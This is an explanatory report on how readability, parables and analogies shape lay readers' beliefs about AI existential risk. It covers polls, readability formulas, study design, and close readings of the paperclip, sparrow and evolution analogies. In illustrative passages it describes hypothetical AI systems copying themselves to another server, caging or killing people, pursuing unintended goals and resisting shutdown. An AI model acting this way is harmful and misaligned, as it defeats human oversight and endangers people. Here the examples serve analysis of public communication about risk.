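# How reading level, parables and other narrative devices affect what lay readers believe about AI risk

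## The question, the readers and the texts

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Specialists argued about it for years before most of the public had heard of it. Lay readers are people with no professional or long-standing knowledge of AI or of the debate about its risks. Writers who explain the risk to them often shorten their sentences and leave out technical terms, and many open with a parable, an analogy or a story. They assume that these devices persuade people.

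Campaigners disagree about what kind of writing works. In 2025 the blog Astral Codex Ten published a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the reviewer, the institute wants a ban on research that makes AI more capable, and it expects the public to rally if someone puts the case clearly and without hedging. More moderate people in the field expect a cautious tone to keep academics, companies and governments willing to talk. He says each camp sincerely holds its position and also thinks its own way of writing is better publicity. Both could be right only if they have different audiences in mind.

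No published experiment on AI risk appears to have changed only a text's reading level or compared a parable with a plain statement of the same argument. Researchers rely mostly on indirect evidence: analysis of the texts themselves, experiments on other topics, experiments on texts about AI, surveys taken before and after a talk or article, and readers' own accounts.

### The basic case for AI risk

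AI systems are growing more capable and may surpass people at planning, research and most other mental work. Developers train these systems by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing in goals by hand, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that training produces the goals they intend. A system with the wrong goals may still behave well while people can correct it. Once it is much more capable than they are, it could pursue those goals against their wishes, and they might be unable to stop it.

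The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten takes this case seriously but puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 percent, while he guesses that the institute puts it at around 95 to 99 percent. He also describes an objection he finds reasonable, which is that the case depends on a chain of steps. AI smarter than people has to arrive, spread through the economy and overcome the advantages that people start with, and each step could fail or take decades. The probabilities multiply, so three steps at 50 percent each leave one chance in eight. Someone who gives the steps low odds or long delays can place the danger a century away, by which time people may understand the problem much better. The reviewer replies that it is hard to find numbers that bring the chance of the worst outcome in the next decade below 5 or 10 percent. Two people can therefore follow the argument equally well and still reach different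 conclusions, because they disagree about how likely each step is and how soon it would happen.

### Reading level, analogy, parable and narrative

People who discuss "accessible" writing on AI risk often run together several features of a text that are in fact separate.

| Feature | What it is | Example about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level | An estimate of the schooling a reader needs for a text, usually computed from sentence length and word length | "We do not know how to give an AI the goals we want" has a lower reading level than "Reliable specification of objectives for advanced systems remains an unsolved problem." |
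| Analogy | A claim that relations in a familiar case also hold in an unfamiliar one | Evolution shaped people to have children and people invented contraception, so training may likewise leave an AI with wants that its developers never intended. |
| Parable | A short invented story that the reader is meant to apply to a different, real case | Gods who play a board game with living species scoff at the ape-god, whose creature has no claws or armour, and fail to see what its brain will do. |
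| Narrative | Any text that tells of particular characters and events in sequence | An engineer discovers one evening that the model she is testing has copied itself to another server, and by morning her manager has told her to keep quiet. |

The ape-god story and the comparison with evolution both come from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Parables are one kind of narrative. Others include scenarios, such as the engineer's story if its author offers it as a way the real future could go, and truthful news reports, such as one about a laboratory accident. An analogy needs no characters or events, but a parable usually contains an analogy. For example, the reader of the ape-god story has to apply its lesson about brains to machines.

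Reading level varies independently of all this. In the parable, the redwood-god argues that apes will never reach space, and one of his sentences is 39 words long and describes a metabolism that purifies rocket fuel. A readability formula would rate that sentence as difficult. The reviewer's own summary of the basic case has no characters or plot, and one of its sentences is six words long. The summary does contain an analogy, comparing AI's possible relation to humans with humans' relation to chimpanzees.

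Authors also combine the features within a few pages. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a series of stories about Mink, an imaginary chatbot built to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and cages people so that they will chat with it around the clock. In another, it prefers artificial partners and kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares call the first version a toy example, far too simple to be a forecast, and use the series to develop their analogy with evolution. Suppose that people who read about Mink come away more worried than people who read a technical paper. The two texts differ in vocabulary, in the presence of a story, in the analogy and probably in length, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. To find out, an experimenter has to change one feature and hold the others fixed.

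### Understanding, belief, concern and policy support

Comprehension is what a reader can correctly report or infer after reading, as measured by a test. It is distinct from how easy the text felt. Belief is how likely the reader thinks the text's conclusion is to be true. Concern is how much the risk worries the reader, or how high it ranks among their other worries. Policy support is agreement with some action, such as a pause in AI development. Persuasion is a change in belief, concern or policy support that a message causes.

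A reader might think that a machine without a body can do no harm. After reading the parable of the gods, she can explain how a creature with nothing but a good brain came to dominate the planet. But she also thinks such machines are a hundred years off, and the parable doesn't cover timing, so her estimate of the risk doesn't change. A researcher who asked her only for a probability would conclude that the parable did nothing, and would miss the improvement in her understanding that a comprehension test would show.

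Polls show similar gaps on a large scale, though they measure standing opinion and not the effect of any text. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports belief without much concern in the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of those voters, 27 percent called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. The magazine's analysts suggest that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect on their own lives.

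People can also accept the conclusion without accepting one of the main premises. Android Central (2025) reported on a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, conducted for Yahoo in October 2025, with the headline finding that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. Yet 61 percent in the same survey thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since both groups are majorities of the same sample, they must overlap. Some people in both may expect destruction by another route, such as a war that people fight with AI, and others may have answered each question without considering the other. The number of people who believe the conclusion is therefore a poor guide to how many have followed the basic case.

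Concern is also awkward to measure because people's answers may reflect either how probable an event seems or how terrible it would be. YouGov usually asks people how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. Someone who gives extinction a 1 percent chance could sensibly reply "very concerned".

### What the public thought by late 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73 percent of Americans were very (38 percent) or somewhat (35 percent) concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A good part of the 73 percent may therefore have had misuse in mind, which is not what the basic case is about.

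Earlier that month the research firm Public First polled American adults for the news outlet Politico. Of the 2,064 people who answered online between 13 and 15 September, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity: 17 percent thought destruction almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22 percent saw very little risk or none. The poll took place at an unusual time, when a researcher had just left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that the technology could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development.

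The gap between The Argument's 27 percent and the 63 percent does not show that belief doubled over the summer, because "likely" is a higher bar than "a moderate chance", and one poll sampled registered voters while the other sampled all adults. A question that keeps the same wording from year to year is a better guide. When YouGov asked 20,810 Americans in 2023 about the end of the human race, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2024) found 39 percent. YouGov (2025) found 37 percent in March and 43 percent in June, with a June sample of 1,112 and a margin of error of about 4 points. Concern thus fell and then rose, but by June 2025 it had not clearly passed its 2023 level.

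The later rise came from liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Party differences are smaller when the question is about likelihood. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. In the same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

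People's views on AI policy do not simply follow from how worried they are. Quinnipiac University found that 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. That is 13 points more than the share concerned about human survival, so at least 13 percent of respondents backed the rule without reporting that concern. Fewer people supported stronger measures than reported the fear. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favoured a pause, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people but want to slow development rather than stop it.

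The annual fear survey from Chapman University in California needs more caution, because its headline result concerns harms other than extinction. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI entered the top ten fears for the first time in 2026, with harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh. A Greek report, Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, gives the shares as 51.9 and 49.7 percent of 1,221 adults surveyed in April. The questionnaire also explains part of the jump in rank. The alphabetical list in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) has only one entry under artificial intelligence, on the replacement of workers, and 49.2 percent already feared that.

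Readers' growing familiarity with AI affects how far older studies apply to them. In 2016, when YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5 percent chose robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number* (2023) describes the sudden rise that followed the arrival of ChatGPT and the first widely publicised warnings from people in the field. By February and March 2026, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 78 percent of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 4 percent had heard nothing. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who had never used an AI tool fell from 33 percent in April 2025 to 27 percent in March 2026. The Annenberg and Quinnipiac figures are about AI in general and do not establish that people have met the argument for existential risk, but after the headlines of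 September 2026 few readers can be as new to the idea as most were in 2016.

Experiments and surveys from 2016 to 2024 therefore studied a different public from today's. Readers who already see a significant risk have less room to become more concerned, and those who have heard the warnings and dismissed them may need an answer to a particular doubt more than an introduction. The messengers' reputation has also changed. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the Politico poll, 26 percent thought those leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. A parable that persuaded readers in 2018 might have less effect today because many readers already hold the belief it was meant to produce, or more effect because they can now connect it with real incidents.

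## How reading level, understanding and belief change are measured

An experiment on reading level needs a way to measure it. Researchers usually turn to a readability formula, and the most common is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The answer is a grade in the American school system. A text that scores 8 should suit an eighth-grader, who is 13 or 14 years old, and a score of 16 corresponds to the end of a four-year university degree. An older formula, Flesch Reading Ease, uses the same two averages with different weights and gives higher scores to easier texts:

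reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

### Where the formulas came from

Rudolf Flesch, a campaigner for plain English, worked out the Reading Ease formula in the early 1940s and published it in *A new readability yardstick* (1948). In *How to Write Plain English*, he recalls that formulas based on lists of familiar words had not worked for adult reading matter. He counted sentence length because, he argued, readers have to keep ideas in mind until the full stop, and longer sentences contain more of them. He set a score of 60 as the minimum for plain English, which is about 20 words per sentence and one and a half syllables per word. By his count, *Reader's Digest* scored 65, the *New York Times* 39 and the US tax code minus 6.

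The grade formula came from the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of its recruits. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test that assigned each a school grade. The same people then took a cloze test, in which they tried to fill in blanks that replaced every fifth word in passages from Navy manuals. A passage received the grade at which half the readers filled in at least 35 percent of the blanks correctly. The researchers then used regression on the 18 graded passages to find the weights for sentence length and word length that best reproduced the grades.

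Every grade level that the formula produces today is therefore based on 18 short passages on subjects such as welding and rope. Kincaid and colleagues describe readability formulas as accurate only to within one grade, but their results imply that the new formula missed the tested grade by about two grades on average, and by more than one grade for 13 of the 18 passages. An experimenter who compares a grade 9 text with a grade 10 text can't be confident that readers would find the second one harder.

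### A worked example

One step in the basic case for AI risk is the claim that a capable system would seek resources no matter what its developers trained it to do. Here are three ways to write that claim.

| Version | Text | Words | Syllables | Grade | Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | "Sufficiently capable optimizers instrumentally converge upon acquiring resources irrespective of their terminal objectives." | 13 | 38 | 24.0 | −53.7 |
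| Plain | "A very capable machine will want money and power, whatever its goal is, because they help with almost any goal." | 20 | 31 | 10.5 | 55.4 |
| Clipped | "A very capable machine will want money and power. They help with almost any goal." | 15 | 23 | 5.4 | 69.5 |

The technical version's grade level is 0.39 × 13 + 11.8 × 38/13 − 15.59 = 24.0. The plain version's longer sentence adds 2.7 grades, but its shorter words take off 16.2. The plain version also includes a part of the argument missing from the technical one, the reason machines with different goals would all want resources.

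The clipped version scores best of the three. Its words are barely shorter than the plain version's, and 4.9 of the 5.1 grades it gains come from its shorter sentences. The writer shortened them by cutting "because" and "whatever its goal is". Readers can still work out that the second sentence gives the reason for the first, but those who don't will see two separate remarks about machines and money. The formula doesn't measure whether readers make that connection. Changing "because" to "although" in the plain version wouldn't affect its score either, since both words have two syllables, but the argument would no longer make sense.

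A text can score a low grade without this loss. This version keeps every step and scores 4.6, lower than the clipped version, although it is nearly twice as long: "A very capable machine will want money and power. This is true whatever its goal is. The reason is that they help with almost any goal." Someone editing only to lower the score could produce either version.

### What the formulas miss, and newer measures

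Linguists call the links that hold a text together its cohesion. They include connecting words such as "because" and "therefore", pronouns with a clear referent, and key nouns repeated from one sentence to the next. Splitting a sentence in two improves a text's readability score but often removes a link. Flesch's first tip for a better score is to split sentences, and he tells writers to start the new ones with "And", "But" or "Or", which preserves some of the connection. Kincaid and colleagues saw a weakness in any formula that includes sentence length, because writers can so easily improve the score by splitting sentences.

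The formulas don't account for readers' prior knowledge either. In the Navy data, a passage on when to salute scored 9.3 on the new formula, but the cloze test put it at 5.8. A passage on making rope scored 11.8, but the cloze test put it at 16.1. The most likely explanation for the first gap is that recruits already knew when to salute. Prior knowledge would also affect how well readers understand a text about AI. "Alignment" and "agent" are ordinary words of two or three syllables, but a lay reader may know both and still miss what a specialist means by them.

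*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) checked readability formulas against eye movements. The study recorded 638 adults as they read paragraphs from *Guardian* news articles, some in the original wording and some in a version that language teachers had simplified. Each pair of paragraphs covered the same content, so the topic could not explain a difference in reading. With the simplified text, native speakers spent about 12 milliseconds less on each word, and people who had learned English as a second language spent 32 milliseconds less. Traditional formulas, commercial systems from education and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) all did poorly at predicting where reading would become easier.

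Simple properties of the words did better, and the best overall was surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it. A word has a surprisal of three bits if a language model gives it a one-in-eight chance of coming next, and one bit if the chance is one in two. The original *Guardian* paragraphs averaged 5.01 bits per word and the simplified ones 4.77. Surprisal is a good guide to how smoothly people read, but because familiar phrases about killer robots would score very well even when strung together without an argument, it doesn't show whether readers followed the reasoning.

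Perplexity is a different measure with a similar name. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, calculated it from how varied an argument's vocabulary is, and used it with the grade formula to compare arguments by a chatbot with arguments by people. The chatbot's arguments had more varied vocabulary and a higher reading grade level, so the two measures agreed in this comparison.

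The clipped version above needs to be checked for lost content. Researchers at Google built such a check when they trained a language model to simplify texts. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), a second model broke the original into single claims, looked for each claim in the rewritten text, and gave penalty points for anything missing, added or distorted. A lost nuance added two points and a factual distortion added four. The researchers set these weights by judgement, so the total is a rough guide, but a check of this kind should catch a missing "whatever its goal is". They also had a language model rate readability from 1 to 10, because changes in the Flesch-Kincaid score had matched human ratings poorly. Given the eye-tracking results, that rating should be treated with some caution too.

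### Testing what readers understood

All of these measure the text. Comprehension has to be tested on readers, usually with cloze tests, multiple-choice questions and questions that readers answer in their own words.

Guidroz and colleagues tested understanding with multiple-choice questions. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified versions of texts on medicine, law, finance and other subjects. Each text had two questions with five options each, so guessing alone would give 20 percent accuracy. Average accuracy was 44.3 percent with the original versions and 48.2 percent with the simplified ones, a gain of 3.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3).

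Several of the researchers' choices would carry over to a text about AI risk. The question writers had not seen the simplified versions, so they could not favour the new wording. Some participants could look back at the text while they answered and some could not, because looking back turns a test of memory into a test of reading. The gain was about the same either way. In small trials beforehand, the researchers had learned that long texts made people search for the answer and that answers in people's own words were often too short to grade. They had also found that people with expertise answered from what they already knew, so they screened out anyone with an educational background in the subject. That would not be enough for AI, since most people have picked up something from the news. Adding a group that answers the questions without reading anything would show how much of the score comes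 from the text.

The kind of question matters as much as the format. Readers of the plain and clipped versions would answer "What will a very capable machine want?" equally well. To find out whether losing "because" hurt comprehension, researchers would need to ask a question that depends on the link between the two sentences, such as "Would a machine whose only goal is to design better batteries want money, and why?"

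Many studies ask people how well they understood a text instead of testing them. Guidroz and colleagues did both, and the simplified texts raised self-rated confidence by 0.24 points and ease by 0.33 points on five-point scales. These ratings are easy to collect and can help a writer judge whether readers will keep going, but they cannot replace a test, because people can feel that they understand a text when they don't.

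### Measuring belief

Researchers can measure belief in AI existential risk by asking people how probable they think it is, whether they agree with a statement about it, or whether they support a policy.

Asking for a probability is the most direct way to measure belief, and the answers can be compared with experts' estimates. But lay readers find probabilities hard to give, and some write 50 percent when they mean that they have no idea. Averages can also mislead, because a reader who doubles her estimate from 1 to 2 percent barely moves the group average, while one who jumps from 10 to 90 percent moves it a lot. The answer format can affect the result too, since it is hard to enter "one in ten thousand" on a slider from 0 to 100.

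Agreement scales are easier to answer but vaguer. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how readers see it. They asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the statement that once AI systems are advanced enough, humans "may no longer be able to turn them off". Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent can agree that this may happen. A shift from "agree" to "strongly agree" could therefore reflect a higher probability estimate, more confidence in the same estimate, or stronger feelings about the outcome.

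Policy support is the measure closest to what campaigners care about, but it depends heavily on which policy the researcher names. In the September 2026 polls, safety standards for AI companies had far more support than a pause. A text could raise support for a pause but show no effect on support for standards, because almost everyone already supported them.

### What can distort the results

The difficulty with standards is a ceiling effect, in which people who start at the top of a scale cannot move up it. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 38 percent of people were already "very concerned", so a text that moved everyone else up one step would raise the average by only 0.62 of a step. Using a finer scale or a harder question helps reduce this problem.

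A demand effect occurs when participants guess what answer the researcher hopes for and give it. Someone who gives an opinion on AI, reads three pages of warnings and then gets the same question again can see what the study is about. Comparing two versions of the same argument removes most of this problem, since both groups would make the same guess. The problem would remain if one version were more obviously meant to persuade, as a parable with a heavy-handed moral might be.

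Asking the same question before and after reading can also hide a real change, because people remember their first answer and may stick to it to look consistent. Hou and colleagues avoided this on some topics by using different questions before and after. This did not bias their main comparison, between texts with and without human terms, because both groups faced the same change of questions. But they analysed another group, which read articles about the dangers of AI, only by comparing its answers before and after. That group's faith in safety testing fell, and part of the drop could have come from the new questions. Its view of AI's effect on society also became more negative, which is firmer evidence because that question stayed the same. Researchers could instead keep the same question but first ask it several days before the reading, so that people are less likely to remember their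 answers.

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but drop-out can make them differ. This is an acute problem for research on reading level, because a hard text drives away weaker readers and leaves the stronger ones. Excluding people who fail a comprehension test has the same effect. Hou and colleagues kept only those who got at least 7 of 9 questions right. Of the 200 people who read about chatbots in human terms, 25 failed, compared with 38 of the 200 who read a version without those terms. For the two texts about recommendation systems, 9 readers of one and 10 of the other failed. If the people who fail differ in their views of AI from those who pass, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. It is safer to analyse everyone who was assigned a text, whether or not they understood it.

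Even a clean comparison may show only the effect of the particular pair of texts tested. Suppose that parables raise concern by 0.1 standard deviations on average, and that the effects of individual parables vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true effect of any one parable could then easily lie between −0.1 and 0.3. Adding readers would make the estimate for that parable more precise but wouldn't show how well others work. Testing 16 parables would reduce the standard error due to variation between parables to 0.025. Guidroz and colleagues had 31 texts, but chose to add participants rather than texts because writing good questions takes time. Their average result therefore generalizes better to other readers than to other texts.

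If texts differ in several ways at once, even a large set of them cannot isolate the effect of reading level. Carrasco-Farré reanalysed an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which people rated their agreement with one of 56 claims before and after reading an argument for it, written by a chatbot or a human. The chatbot's arguments averaged a reading level of grade 13.3 and the human ones 12.2, and the two were about equally persuasive. This does not show that reading level makes no difference, because the chatbot also used more moral language, which may have made up for its harder prose. Carrasco-Farré does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

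### How many readers an experiment needs

Changes of style are likely to have small effects, and small effects need large samples. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it does not. For two equal groups the number of readers needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

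The standardised effect, d, is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power, and the 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 takes 392 readers per group, and detecting d = 0.1 takes 1,568, because halving the effect quadruples the sample. If people's estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, d = 0.1 is a shift of 2.5 points.

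Asking readers about the belief before they read, as well as after, reduces the number of readers an experiment needs. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the analysis can adjust for differences that existed before reading, and the required sample falls to (1 − r²) times its original size. At r = 0.7 this factor is 0.51, so an experiment that would have needed 1,568 readers per group needs 800.

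Testing whether parables help more in difficult prose than in easy prose takes far more readers than testing whether they help on average. The natural design is two-by-two, with easy or difficult wording, each with and without a parable. To detect an average parable effect of d = 0.1, a researcher compares half the readers with the other half and needs about 3,100 in all. To detect a difference of 0.1 between the parable's effects in easy and difficult prose, she has to estimate each effect with half the readers, then subtract one uncertain estimate from the other. Together, these two steps quadruple the number of readers needed to about 12,500, or about 6,400 with a baseline measure that correlates with the outcome at r = 0.7.

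The experiment by Hou and colleagues had this two-by-two form. Its texts described either chatbots or recommendation systems, with or without human terms, and 718 readers remained across the four groups. By the formula above, a sample of that size can reliably detect an average effect of about 0.2 standard deviations of the change in people's answers, and a difference between effects of about 0.4. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. For the average effect of human terms, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on one. For whether the effect differed between chatbots and recommendation systems, they favoured no difference on 4 outcomes and were inconclusive on 9, which is consistent with the sample's lower sensitivity to differences between effects.

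## What parables and analogies do inside the argument for AI risk

Before comparing a parable with a plain statement of the same argument, an experimenter has to read the parable closely to work out what that argument is. Close reading shows what people have to accept to reach the writer's conclusion, but not how many of them accept it.

### How an analogy works

Psychology's standard account of analogy comes from Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which calls the familiar case the base and the unfamiliar one the target. People carry over relations between objects from the base to the target, but not the properties of single objects. When they hear that an atom is like the solar system, they infer that electrons go round the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

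People also leave some relations out of an analogy. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, yet people apply only the difference in mass to the atom. Gentner attributes this to a preference, which she calls systematicity, for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit depend on one another, while temperature plays no part in how the planets move. In practice, systematicity favours chains of cause and effect, which are common in stories.

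Matching relations in this way produces inferences about the target but doesn't test them. Gentner calls their plausibility "a separate matter". An analogy fails when its conclusion depends on a relation that the target lacks. Heat escapes from a house much as water escapes from a punctured tank, but the house doesn't get noticeably lighter as the tank does. Gentner also reports that people rated analogies as most apt when they found the most relations in them. A parable with a tightly connected plot may therefore feel right to readers even if some of its connections don't hold for AI.

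In a later encyclopedia entry, *Analogy* (2025), Gentner writes that people often fail to think of a useful earlier case they know, and that the cases they recall tend to look like the new one on the surface. She notes that other researchers have disputed both findings. If the findings hold, a person who hears about dangerous AI will think of film robots long before contraception, so a writer who wants readers to consider the comparison with contraception has to supply it.

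### Three parables and their premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagines that well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Its top goal is making paperclips, so it converts the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Readers can't blame the disaster on a wicked goal. The reference article *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips arouse little feeling, unlike winning wars or curing cancer.

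Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows. Tired of building nests, they imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help, and they decide to look for an owl's egg. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, wants to learn how to tame owls first. An elder replies that taming sounds very difficult, so they should get the egg and deal with taming later. The flock sets off, and the few who stay behind find it hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

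*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains many such stories. Soares says in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that it is about 60,000 words long and written for a broad audience. SuperSummary's study guide outlines its three parts: the case that superintelligence would kill everyone, a story about an AI named Sable, and a call for a worldwide halt that governments would enforce by treaty. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nearly every chapter either opens with an allegory or is fiction. They have a stake in the dispute because they run Mechanize, an automation company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

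Chapter 5 opens with a parable about intelligent aliens who care intensely about the exact number of stones in their nests. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most other species would not choose a civilization in which every home holds a large prime number of stones, because "there are just a lot of other ways to be". They argue that most powerful AIs likewise would not choose a future full of happy, free people.

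The table breaks each story into steps. A premise is "argued" if the story contains a reason for it, and "supplied" if the writer builds it into the plot without giving a reason.

| Story element | Claim about AI | Premise the reader must grant | Argued or supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paperclips:** a brilliant machine wants only paperclips | A very capable system can have a worthless goal | Intelligence does not bring good goals with it | Supplied |
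| It turns the Earth into factories | A system with a harmless-sounding goal would take what people need to live | More resources help with almost any goal | Argued |
| Nobody stops it | People would lose a conflict with such a system | It is much stronger than everyone else combined | Supplied |
| **Sparrows:** the flock wants an owl as a servant | Companies are building systems that could overpower people | A useful AI would be dangerous unless someone tamed it | Supplied |
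| The elder puts off the question of taming | Developers are leaving safety until too late | Nobody can tame the system once it is strong | Argued, briefly |
| **Nests:** aliens care about the number of stones | Values that seem obvious to us are one set among many | Minds can hold very different values | Argued |
| Other species don't share their taste | Most powerful AIs would not want people to flourish | Developers' efforts to give AI our values make little difference | Supplied |

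Readers can check the claim about resources for themselves, since more steel always means more paperclips, but Bostrom stipulates the machine's goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that arguments of this kind depend on two meanings of intelligence. A superintelligence is supposed to exceed people in every domain, which should include ethics, but a machine that never questions its paperclips is intelligent only in being good at getting what it wants. Defenders can answer that a machine might understand ethics and not care. The story includes neither point, so a reader who finds the machine too stupid to be frightening has noticed a real premise, that a superintelligence could keep such a goal, rather than simply missing the lesson.

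The sparrow fable depends on what readers already know about owls. The story stops before any owl has hatched or harmed anyone, but readers know that owls eat small birds. Nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligent machines, and whether they would be dangerous by default is in dispute. Bostrom does give a reason for learning to tame owls first, and he is fair to the other side in admitting how hard that is to practise without an owl. Developers make a similar point when they say that safety research needs capable systems to study. The comparison is weakest on timing. The sparrows go from no owl to an owl, while AI developers build a series of systems and can practise on the weaker ones. Barnett and colleagues emphasize this difference, because cars and planes became safer through successive versions.

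Readers have noticed that the nest parable lacks a premise. In the *IABIED misc discussion thread* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader calls the passage a counting argument: there are far more possible preferences than ones we would like, so an AI will probably end up with the wrong ones. The reader accepts that a narrow target is easier to miss, but denies that this alone shows developers will miss it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their prediction to saying that your next lottery ticket won't win. But a lottery machine draws at random, and no one was trying to give the aliens human tastes, whereas AI developers are trying to give their systems particular values. To reach the conclusion, readers have to believe that those efforts will mostly fail. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the previous chapter to support that premise, and the main analogy there is with evolution.

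### Contraception and sweeteners

Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sugar, salt and fat. In the book's example, as SuperSummary recounts it, people now often prefer ice cream to a higher-calorie mix of bear fat, honey and salt, and some eat sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Contraception is similar because it separates sex from having children.

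| In evolution | Claim about AI | Premise the reader must grant | Argued or supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection favoured people who passed on more genes | Training favours systems that score well | The two processes shape minds in similar ways | Supplied |
| People came to want sex and sweet food, not copies of their genes | AI will want things that merely went along with good scores | Rewarding a result does not create a wish for that result | Argued, from one real case |
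| Technology let people choose contraception and sucralose | A more capable AI will satisfy its wants in ways that defeat its developers' purpose | Nobody corrects those wants before the AI gains new options | Supplied |

Unlike the parable of the sparrows who seek an owl, the example of people using contraception is real. It shows that a process of selection can produce minds that want something other than what it selected for, but not how often this happens. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* sets the reasoning out in steps: evolution is like the measure of error that developers train an AI to reduce, humans don't want to reduce evolution's version of it, and therefore AIs won't want to reduce theirs. The leap from a single case to every AI is plain in that form, but much harder to notice in a passage about ice cream.

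An obvious reply is that many people do want children. On the book's website, in *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a thought experiment about a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other machinery and prevents every illness. They expect that parents would eventually welcome it for their children, which would show that people care about their families and not their genes. They think an AI that cared about friendliness in this way would find some hollow substitute for it. Their guess about parents is believable, but the analogy now relies on what people might do rather than what they have done.

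Much of the disagreement is about why human wants diverged from reproduction. One possible cause is that selection acted only on results. People who liked sugar survived, whatever their reasons for eating it. AI training is similar in this respect, because developers reward behaviour. Another possible cause is that genes are a crude way to specify a goal. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little of the information in a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every parameter in the network. If rewarding results is enough to cause the divergence, the analogy holds. If the divergence came mostly from the limits of the genome, the analogy doesn't support the conclusion about AI, because AI training doesn't have those limits.

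Different analogies for the same technology can create different moods. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, another LessWrong post, compares training to breeding dogs. Breeders choose the animals' surroundings and decide which behaviour to favour, much as developers choose data and rewards, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare training to a human upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Both comparisons are more reassuring than the contraception analogy. The dog analogy still leaves room for worry, because superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with owners they liked better. The post also concedes that a model can understand what its developers want without being motivated by it, and that no analogy can substitute for studying how training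 works.

The analogy to evolution can still help readers notice a feature of training, such as that developers reward results and not reasons. If the writer then argues from that feature itself, the differences between genomes and neural networks matter much less.

### Scenarios and the cost of detail

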